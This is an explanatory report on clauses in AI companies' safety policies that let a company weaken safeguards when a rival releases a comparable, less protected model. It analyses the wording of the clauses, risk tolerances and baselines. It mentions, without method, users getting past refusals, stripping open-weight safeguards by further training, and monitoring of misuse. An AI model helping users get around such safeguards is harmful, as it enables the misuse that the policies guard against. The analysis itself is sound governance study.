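# Zero or small added risk as the test for relaxing safeguards on AI models

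## What it means to relax a safeguard because little risk is added

Many AI companies publish safety policies that commit them to stronger protections for more dangerous models. Several of these policies allow a company to weaken its protections if a rival has already released a comparable model with weaker ones. The usual justification is that this adds little or no risk beyond what the rival's model already poses. But "no added risk" is a stricter test than "little added risk", so two companies in the same position could reach opposite decisions if they applied different tests.

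At least 12 companies had published or announced a safety policy of this general kind by November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues found that at least six companies' policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

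In a typical case, a company tests a new model and finds that it can give serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Under its own policy, the company must now train the model to refuse such requests, watch for users who get around the refusals, and guard the model against theft. Then it learns that a rival has been selling a model of about the same ability with hardly any of these protections. It seems that an attacker the company turns away can go to the rival instead, so the company begins to question what its safeguards still achieve.

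Safeguards use computing power and can put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards, and adds that pausing the training of its most capable models in September 2026 hurt it competitively. Williams and colleagues observe that none of the safety policies gives competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing safeguards, though they suspect that it plays a part.

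There are real examples of both parts of this situation. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI must therefore apply stronger safeguards to it. Rivals include developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters (the weights) for anyone to download. Users can remove such a model's safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its capability gap with the United States. OpenAI would still have to determine whether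 any open model matches Astra before relaxing safeguards on that ground.

### The basic terms

A safeguard, which some companies call a "mitigation", is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about growing a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company began rewriting in 2026, sorts safeguards against malicious users by what each should achieve. Robustness means that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, because it refuses and withstands attempts to trick it. Usage monitoring catches users who do get such help before they do an unacceptable amount of harm, and trust-based access keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. Other safeguards include security controls and measures against a model that causes harm on its own initiative. A company can relax one safeguard without changing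 the others, so "weaker safeguards" may mean less strict refusals, less monitoring or access for more customers.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and only help beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021 counts. This improvement in a person's chances is usually called uplift.

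The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes an "if-then" structure that links thresholds to safeguards. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) If a model has the dangerous ability, the developer adds safeguards and checks whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Relaxing a safeguard changes the "then" part. The model is as capable as before and still above the threshold, but the developer requires less of itself.

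Absolute risk is the total expected harm from all sources in a given state of the world. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. For example, an attack that would kill 100,000 people and has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year contributes 100 expected deaths a year.

Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a given situation and a baseline situation. If a new model raises expected deaths from 100 to 103 a year, its marginal risk is 3 deaths a year relative to the same world without that model. Relative to a world without any modern AI, where expected deaths might have been 80 a year, the marginal risk is 23. A marginal risk figure therefore means little without its baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed company policies and found that developers often leave the baseline unclear.

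### The change in total risk, and two rules

A company that is thinking of relaxing a safeguard needs one particular difference. Write R for absolute risk. Then:

ΔR = R(safeguards relaxed, rival's model available) − R(safeguards kept, rival's model available)

The rival's model is present in both terms, so any harm it causes regardless of the company's choice cancels, and ΔR contains only the harm that depends on that choice. If the company instead compared the relaxed world with the world before the rival's release, it would be measuring the combined effect of the release and the relaxation. R is a total that covers harm through the company's model, harm through the rival's, and harm from anything other people or companies do in response to the relaxation.

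The two tests can now take an exact form:

- Zero-increase rule: the company may relax only if ΔR ≤ 0.
- Small-increase rule: the company may relax if ΔR ≤ ε, where ε, the tolerance, is some fixed amount above zero.

These names are only for convenience, since the literature has no settled ones. The tolerance ε has the same unit as total risk R, such as expected deaths a year, and somebody has to choose it. Suppose total risk is 100 with the safeguards and 101 without them, so ΔR is 1. The zero-increase rule forbids the relaxation, while the small-increase rule permits it if ε is 2 and forbids it if ε is 0.5. The zero-increase rule uses "≤" rather than "=" because a relaxation could in principle lower total risk, for example if looser refusals helped the defenders of computer systems more than the attackers.

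Neither rule limits R itself. A relaxation with a ΔR of zero passes both, whether total risk is 100 or 10,000. Other tests do cap a model's risk. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, exceeds acceptable levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of company policies, prefers this kind of standard. It objects that OpenAI's marginal-risk clause makes the company's tolerance for residual risk depend on what other companies do, and argues that the company should set its tolerance beforehand and derive the required safeguards from it. This objection applies to both rules, since even the strict one takes the rival's conduct as given and measures only the change in risk from there.

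### Releasing a model and relaxing its safeguards

It is easy to confuse ΔR with the marginal risk of releasing the model at all. The latter compares a world in which the company releases its model with a world in which it does not, again with the rival's model present in both. Two lines of invented figures, in expected deaths a year, are enough to show that the quantities can differ:

| | No release | Release with full safeguards | Release with relaxed safeguards | Added by the relaxed release | ΔR |
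|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 100 | 110 | 111 | 11 | 1 |
| Case B | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 | 5 |

In case A, the model is dangerous even with full safeguards, perhaps because determined users get around them, and relaxing them makes matters only slightly worse. The company can truthfully report that the relaxation adds 1, even though releasing the model adds 11. In case B, the model with full safeguards lowers total risk, for instance by helping defenders find flaws first, and relaxing the safeguards cancels that reduction. A company that compared release with no release would find no added risk and wrongly conclude that it had met the zero-increase rule, even though ΔR is 5.

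The two quantities stand in a simple relation:

risk added by the relaxed release = risk added by the safeguarded release + ΔR

The two measures agree only if releasing the model with safeguards adds no risk. If a company already sells a model and will keep selling it whether or not it relaxes the safeguards, ΔR is the relevant quantity. But a small ΔR is no reason to think that releasing a model still in the laboratory would be safe.

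Company policies often leave this distinction unclear. The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's framework covers only relaxation, and its condition refers to the adjustment's effect on overall risk, which is close to ΔR. In the passage of its May 2025 policy that Williams and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic justified lower safeguards on the grounds that the increase in risk "attributable to us" would be small. That could mean the risk from lowering the safeguards (1 in case A) or the risk from Anthropic's having such a model in use at all (11 in case A). Meta put the comparison into the threshold itself, counting a model as critical only if the harmful scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A rival's model may then keep Meta's below the threshold, so the question of relaxing safeguards never comes up.

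People outside the companies also confuse relaxing safeguards with adding a model. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's clause as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, although the clause is about the level of safeguards. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* criticizes marginal risk as an excuse for building one more dangerous system when others are already building them. That criticism may well be fair, but it is about adding a model, and a critic of relaxing safeguards would need a further argument.

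### Where marginal risk entered AI policy

The term became prominent around the beginning of 2024, in the debate about open-weight models. One side feared that such models would help people carry out cyberattacks, run scams or make biological weapons, while the other pointed to the benefits for research and competition. A US executive order had instructed the Department of Commerce to report on the matter. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, traces the idea to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who urged people to judge open models against closed ones or against older technology. A longer paper followed in February 2024.

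*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, such as web search. The comparison matters in biology, for example, where researchers had found that open language models can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but the same information was already on the internet.

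Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences against it. The analyst then examines the evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The group checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. It judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and the available defences were poor. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and can hardly be applied to a model with Astra's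 abilities.

The paper is about releasing models, but one passage comes close to the question of relaxing safeguards. It allows the analyst to compare an open release with a more restricted release of the same kind of model, such as through an online service the developer controls, and to ask how good that service's safeguards are. ΔR also compares two ways of offering one model, with the rival's model added to the background. The paper also warns that its framework is an incomplete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

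Companies have since adopted the concept of marginal risk in their policies. The Frontier Model Forum lists heightened marginal risk among the features that make a danger suitable for such a policy. Some companies went on to use competitors' models as the baseline, which Williams and colleagues call unusual compared with other industries. The concept remains central to the debate over open models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), though most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

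Much of the test's appeal is practical, because a difference in risk is often easier to estimate than the total. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can work from records of how often components fail, whereas AI developers rely mostly on qualitative judgement. Williams and colleagues explain that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence to learn from. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) address a similar difficulty in a more ordinary setting, where an organisation wants to replace an existing process with an AI system. The true results of either may be unknowable, arrive too late or cost too much to collect, so the researchers compare the two systems instead of trying to measure the absolute risk of each.

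The added risk, ΔR, can be easier to estimate than the total risk. Two analysts may disagree about whether total risk is 50 or 500 expected deaths a year and still agree on ΔR, provided that they disagree only about causes that the relaxation doesn't affect. Other uncertainties still affect ΔR. If the relaxation leads to one extra attempted attack each year, that attempt adds to ΔR the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the deaths that would follow. An analyst who could not estimate these quantities when calculating total risk cannot estimate them for ΔR either.

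## What the companies' policies permit

A company that wants to relax a safeguard must first check whether its own policy allows it. The relevant passage is usually a paragraph or less, and a single adverb can determine whether the company may add some risk or none. Policies also differ in when the company takes a rival's model into account. Some companies can cite the rival's model to weaken safeguards they would otherwise require. Others consider it earlier, when they decide whether their own model is dangerous enough to need strong safeguards.

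### How to read a relaxation clause

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards normally has a trigger, a test of added risk and some conditions. The trigger is the event that allows the company to consider relaxing them, such as a rival's release of a dangerous model with few protections. The test is what the company must show about the effect on risk. The conditions are what it must do in return, such as announcing the change.

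The test matters more when the trigger for relaxing safeguards is looser. Attackers whom a company turns away can use a rival's model if it has been released, but not if the rival has developed it and kept it in the laboratory. A company that relaxed its safeguards while the rival's model was still unreleased might be the first to offer attackers such help, and ΔR, the change in total risk that the relaxation causes, could be large.

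A company that promises to relax safeguards only if the added risk is small must estimate that risk to show that it is small, whereas a company that says it may relax them because the added risk is small is assuming so. A clause that forbids any increase amounts to the zero-increase rule, but words such as "meaningful", "small" or "material" suggest a tolerance, ε, above zero. Some clauses count only certain harms, or compare the abilities of two models instead of the risk in two situations, so a relaxation can pass the company's test even though total risk rises.

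Conditions do not directly limit the added risk, ΔR. But requiring a company to announce when it relaxes safeguards may discourage it from doing so carelessly, and lets outsiders see that it has used the clause.

### Anthropic

Anthropic began with a strict commitment and a narrow exception. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, and RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's name for its safety policy.)

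Williams and colleagues trace how the exception changed. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless the actor was stopped. The example also assumed that AI would help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

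Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions to help stop the bad actor, whereas later clauses rest on the idea that a rival has made the safeguards less useful. If the plan worked, total risk would fall, so the 2023 wording comes closest to the zero-increase rule, though Anthropic set no explicit test.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with a much more ordinary one, and it kept the new wording in May 2025. Under the May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold once it had implemented the required safeguards and carried out a follow-up assessment. The new clause allowed it to lower those safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world.

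Anthropic said that it might then lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This clause comes closest to the small-increase rule, but Anthropic assumed that the increase would be small and did not commit to checking. Suppose a rival is two months from releasing a model that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic relaxed its safeguards immediately, its model would be the only one giving attackers such help for those two months. The situation satisfies the trigger, but the added risk might be very large during that time.

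In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to reduce that risk to acceptable levels. It no longer promised to consult the authorities before acting, and it did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic dropped the clause in 2026. Version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February, and four smaller revisions followed by July. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it had previously committed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. It now separates the safeguards it plans to put in place regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry,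 which it does not promise to follow alone. This largely removes the need for a relaxation clause, because Anthropic is no longer committed to meeting the more ambitious standards by itself.

How much this matters depends on the danger. For models that could help someone with basic technical training produce known types of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections or stronger ones, whatever its rivals do. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan differs more from what it recommends. It recommends that developers make a strong case that using or stealing the model would not make even attackers backed by leading states significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, log and analyse its AI development, test its models and safeguards, and publish reports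 that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

A competitor's conduct can now also raise Anthropic's obligations, under an appendix on models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match or exceed their efforts, again delaying if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

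But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to match the others. The policy expressly leaves Anthropic free to pause anyway. The result is close to what the old clause allowed, except that Anthropic no longer has to invoke an exception.

Anthropic still expects to argue from marginal risk in some cases, and it has set more requirements for doing so. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other developers' systems unavoidably pose, it must meet extra disclosure requirements. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its judgement, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a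 major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at the company, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

These duties are stricter than the old ones, but they do not limit added risk. They also concern decisions to "move forward" with a model, so they deal mainly with the risk of developing or releasing it. The policy comes closest to limiting ΔR where it covers changes to safeguards described in a risk report. Anthropic must record and report noteworthy changes, and it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting ones do not significantly increase the level of risk. This provision resembles the small-increase rule and applies whether or not a rival has done anything, but it does not cover temporary changes.

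### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had no relaxation clause. The company added one in April 2025 as section 4.3, "Marginal risk", which is the most detailed of the clauses that Williams and colleagues collected. It applies if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability (the two levels at which OpenAI requires stronger safeguards) without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Development alone can be enough, even if attackers have no access to the model. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires only "in that capability area", so a rival's poorly protected biology model would not justify relaxing safeguards against cyberattacks.

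OpenAI's test for adjusting its safeguards is that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". On a strict reading, this forbids any increase, and "meaningfully" only exempts differences too small to detect. This reading has some support, because no company could prove that a change adds no risk at all. On a looser reading, OpenAI may add risk up to some unstated level.

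The looser reading fits the framework better. OpenAI could have required that a relaxation not increase risk, but it added the qualifier "meaningfully". It uses the same word to explain its capability thresholds, which describe abilities that "could meaningfully increase risk of severe harm". If the word has the same sense in section 4.3, a meaningful increase is roughly one large enough to make OpenAI require safeguards in the first place. The clause would then allow more than a negligible increase, which puts it closest to the small-increase rule. A company could still avoid the dispute by following the strict reading, since a relaxation that adds no risk satisfies both.

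The test also depends on the phrase "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If relaxing refusals led to ten more attacks on hospital computers a year, each of which killed a few people, total risk as defined earlier would rise because it includes all harm. But the risk of severe harm in OpenAI's sense might not rise, so the relaxation could pass the test even on the strict reading.

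If OpenAI makes an adjustment, it must publicly acknowledge it, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Requiring more protective safeguards sets a minimum, which Anthropic's clause lacked, but that minimum depends on the other developer. If the other developer had no safeguards, even a weak filter would count as more protective. These conditions don't settle whether total risk would stay level.

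A rival's model can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly. Under section 4.2, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient before recommending deployment. It assesses this risk from other companies' models above the thresholds and public evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI does not explain how the baseline risk should affect the judgement. The group might conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient because a rival's model is already in use. OpenAI would then have no formal adjustment to announce, and section 4.3's requirements for rigorous confirmation and for safeguards above the rival's would not apply.

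In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has no section on marginal risk. Under it, OpenAI may not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. OpenAI decides what is acceptable by reviewing the model's tier of dangerous capability and adding safety margins. It also documents why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might change that.

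For models under both documents, a relaxation therefore has to meet requirements beyond section 4.3. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers smaller catastrophes, including single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A relaxation that made such incidents more likely could satisfy section 4.3 and still raise residual risk above the acceptable level. But OpenAI gives no figure for that level either, so an outsider would find it very hard to prove a breach.

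OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, saying that the existing document no longer fit the systems it was building. Most of that document dates to December 2023, according to Constantin. The rewrite does not appear to have come out by late November. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September, it still used the existing framework and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes new processes such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

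Section 4.3 therefore seems to be OpenAI's latest published wording, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it will keep the section in the rewrite. The section already fits poorly with a model such as Astra. It covers Critical capability, but in April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified any safeguards for that level, so there was no Critical standard to relax. OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified them. It has since set out safeguards for Astra, and would have to decide in a new version whether a rival's conduct can justify lowering those too.

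### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Williams and colleagues collected the wording of these four companies' policies in force in October 2025. Companies revise such policies often, so anyone applying one should check for a later version.

Google DeepMind introduced the idea in February 2025, when it said that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision about security levels, which cover protecting model weights from theft. It may adjust these levels if its model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security, because it considers the marginal benefit of higher security limited in that case.

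The marginal benefit of a safeguard is the risk it prevents, which equals the risk added by removing it (ΔR). "Limited" does not mean zero, so the provision comes closest to the small-increase rule. However, Google DeepMind infers the limited benefit by comparing capabilities, and that inference is sounder for some rivals than for others. A thief gains little by stealing weights similar to those a rival has already published. But if the rival's model is "publicly available" only as an online service, its weights are still secret, and weaker security at Google DeepMind would give thieves a second target. The passages Williams and colleagues reproduce do not require Google DeepMind to announce an adjustment or to stay above the rival's level.

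Under the same provision, security levels might also be adjusted if the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This goes beyond both rules because it would allow a large increase in risk if the benefits were even larger.

Meta counts a model as critical only if the harmful scenario would not occur without it. Its February 2025 framework calls this "uniquely enabling" the scenario. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this but-for test in practice.

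A but-for test can let through a large rise in probability. Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 2% a year without Meta's model and 20% with it. Read literally, the model is not critical, because the attack could occur without it. Meta could instead ask whether an attack, if it came, would probably be due to the model. Write p₀ for the chance without the model and p₁ for the chance with it, and assume that the model never prevents an attack. The share of attacks that would not have happened otherwise is then:

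(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In the example, this share is (20 − 2) / 20, or 90%, so the model would count as critical on this more cautious reading. But the share exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the chance of an attack. A rise from 10% to 19% would pass, although it adds nine percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Meta's test sets no fixed limit on how much risk a model may add, so it matches neither rule.

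Microsoft and Amazon, whose texts also date from February 2025, are less explicit. Microsoft's overall assessment includes the uplift a model gives beyond currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. This is one factor among several, so a rival's model could influence the result without deciding it. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material" uplift beyond publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search, but does not specify whether existing tools include other companies' models. Under either policy, a rival's release could make a new model seem to add less and so keep it below a threshold. Amazon's use of "material" suggests that it tolerates some added ability, which is closer to the small-increase rule, while Microsoft states no limit.

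xAI is among the thirteen organisations that Williams and colleagues list as having published a safety policy. It is not among the six in whose policies they found a comparison with competitors.

### Whether any company has used its clause

There seems to be no publicly known case of a company relaxing its safeguards under one of these clauses. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has made no formal adjustment, because it would have had to announce one. It is weaker evidence about Google DeepMind, whose quoted provision does not require an announcement, and weaker still about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If one of these last three judges that its model adds little to existing tools, it may report only that the model is below a threshold, and outsiders would see no relaxation.

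Anthropic worried that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones. In its July 2026 policy, it wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen". This suggests that Anthropic never had reason to use its old clause, though it did not quite say so.

The safety decisions that OpenAI announced in 2026 tightened its safeguards. It paused training, held back the model GPT-6.1 Astra and required stronger evidence that its models behave as intended. OpenAI also complains that it cannot tell whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. If that is true, it would struggle to give the rigorous confirmation that section 4.3 requires.

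OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before their models exceeded a set capability limit. The proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce this. If every rival complied, relaxation clauses would seldom apply.

### The missing tolerance

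The Anthropic and OpenAI clauses and Google DeepMind's provision on security come closest to the small-increase rule, but none of the three companies gives a number for the increase it would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment mentioned earlier, scored all twelve companies it examined below 25% on defining their risk tolerances. That criterion concerns risk in general, but a company that has not decided how much risk it accepts overall is unlikely to have decided how much relaxing a safeguard may add.

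OpenAI's framework gives no figure for ε, so two careful people could agree that a relaxation adds one expected death a year and still disagree about whether the framework permits it. OpenAI could also choose the figure after seeing the estimate. The zero-increase rule avoids this problem because its tolerance is fixed at zero, but no company has clearly adopted it since 2023. The table compares the companies' wording.

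| Company | Trigger | Test of added risk | Conditions | Nearest rule | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor whom AI could help to stop | None stated | Consult government authorities | Zero increase, by implication | September 2023 |
| Anthropic | Rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | None; Anthropic assumes a small increase | Acknowledge overall risk; press the US government to act | Small increase, assumed | October 2024, kept in May 2025 |
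| Anthropic | Any lasting change to safeguards described in a risk report; no rival needed | Strong attempt to avoid a significant increase | Report noteworthy changes; extra disclosure and approval if marginal risk helps to justify going ahead | Small increase | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, rigorously confirmed | No meaningful increase in overall risk of severe harm | Acknowledge publicly; stay more protective than the rival; share supporting information | Small increase | April 2025 |
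| Google DeepMind | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | Capabilities not meaningfully different | None in the quoted provision | Small increase, inferred from capabilities | September 2025 |
| Meta | None; the comparison is part of the threshold | Scenario would not occur without this particular model | None specific to the comparison | Neither | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | None; the comparison is part of the risk assessment | Uplift beyond current tools, including open-weight models; no limit stated | None specific to the comparison | Neither | February 2025 |
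| Amazon | None; the comparison is part of the threshold | Material uplift beyond public research or existing tools | None specific to the comparison | Small increase, loosely | February 2025 |

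## Choosing the baseline and checking the rival model

Even if a company's policy allows it to relax a safeguard under certain conditions, the company still has to show that those conditions are met. It must decide which situation to measure the added risk against, and find out whether the rival's model is as capable and as poorly protected as it looks. A mistake on either point can make a large increase in risk look like no increase.

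### One model, several baselines

Williams and colleagues give four examples of baselines for assessing an AI model: how well people do the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice can decide the result. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score for general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, scores 150 on this index. Its lead depends heavily on the comparison:

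| Baseline | Model | Score | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier date | GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.0 | 24.0 |
| The company's own earlier model | OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 147.3 | 2.7 |
| A closed rival | xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 2.6 |
| An open-weight rival at the time | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.2 |
| An open-weight rival eight months later | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 151.6 | −1.6 |

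GPT-5 is a huge advance over GPT-4 but adds nothing over Kimi K2.6, and only the baseline differs between the two rows. The smaller differences may not be real, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 runs from about 146 to 158. The index also measures general ability, not danger, so a model could match GPT-5 overall and still be much less capable in biology.

The table omits human performance because the index has no score for people. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, does compare models with human experts. In chemistry and biology, models first reached AISI's expert baseline for open-ended questions in 2024, and they now exceed it by up to 60%. A human baseline like this helps show when models overtake experts. After that it is less useful, because even a new model no better than last year's will seem to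 add a lot.

An expert baseline can also be the wrong comparison for misuse, because most attackers cannot call on a helpful expert. Evaluators should instead measure how much further attackers get with the model than with the help they could otherwise find. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators need to be more rigorous and open about their human baselines for comparisons between people and models to be meaningful.

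A company's own previous model is the easiest baseline to test, since the company has full access to both models. But if the previous model was already dangerous, a small difference between the two is no evidence that the new one is safe.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen reduce the choice of baseline to two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems and might include only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the already available models that most enable harm. A company that cites a rival's model as a reason to relax safeguards is using a post-AI baseline.

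The term "pre-AI" is a little vague. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a 2023 baseline may already include a fairly capable model, depending on the month. The 2021 cut-off in OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology avoids this problem. A company should give an exact date and list the tools it assumes people had.

Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which type of baseline they used. One company may use both. As of June 2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to measure a model's danger before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). But Anthropic's former clause on relaxing safeguards referred to what other developers were doing. The same model could therefore add a great deal of risk under the first test and little under the second. Meta's but-for test used only a post-AI baseline,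 since it counted other advanced models among the existing tools.

Alaga and Chen worry that under a post-AI baseline each model can look safe in isolation while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. A company can follow the first two recommendations on its own, but the third is harder because much of the total risk comes from other companies' models.

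The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar choice. Under a static historical standard, a developer fixes its risk thresholds at one date and never adjusts them. This gives a clear and consistent benchmark, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The Forum doubts that developers could sustain it without industry-wide standards. A static standard also leaves out changes in the world unrelated to AI. If attackers found a much easier way to break into hospital computers, a 2023 baseline would not include it.

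The alternative, marginal assessment, adapts to such changes, but the Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases, each below the limit, add up to a large one. One irresponsible developer could also shift the baseline for everybody by releasing a dangerous model. The Forum calls the choice between the two approaches an open question.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with older safety-critical industries, most of which judge risk before and after safeguards against a stable baseline. AI developers share no baseline, and the researchers fear that changing baselines will hide a rise in absolute risk and create a false sense of safety. The problem is which existing systems developers compare their models with. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no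 more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An AI company that relaxes its safeguards because of a rival is moving towards the worst current practice instead of matching the best.

A fixed pre-AI baseline also has the practical advantage of historical evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to build one. Analysts take a scenario such as a cyberattack and estimate each of its parameters for a world in which nobody uses language models. They rely on how often similar events have happened, on past cases and incident reports, and on experts who review the figures. They then account for the use of language models, and the resulting change in risk is the marginal risk. Analysts using a post-AI baseline have much less historical evidence, because the models in it may be only a few months old. The method applies less well to scenarios in which people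 lose control of an AI system, since there is no earlier record of such events.

### How fast a post-AI baseline moves

Open-weight models show how quickly a post-AI baseline can go out of date. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, so the gap had not closed.

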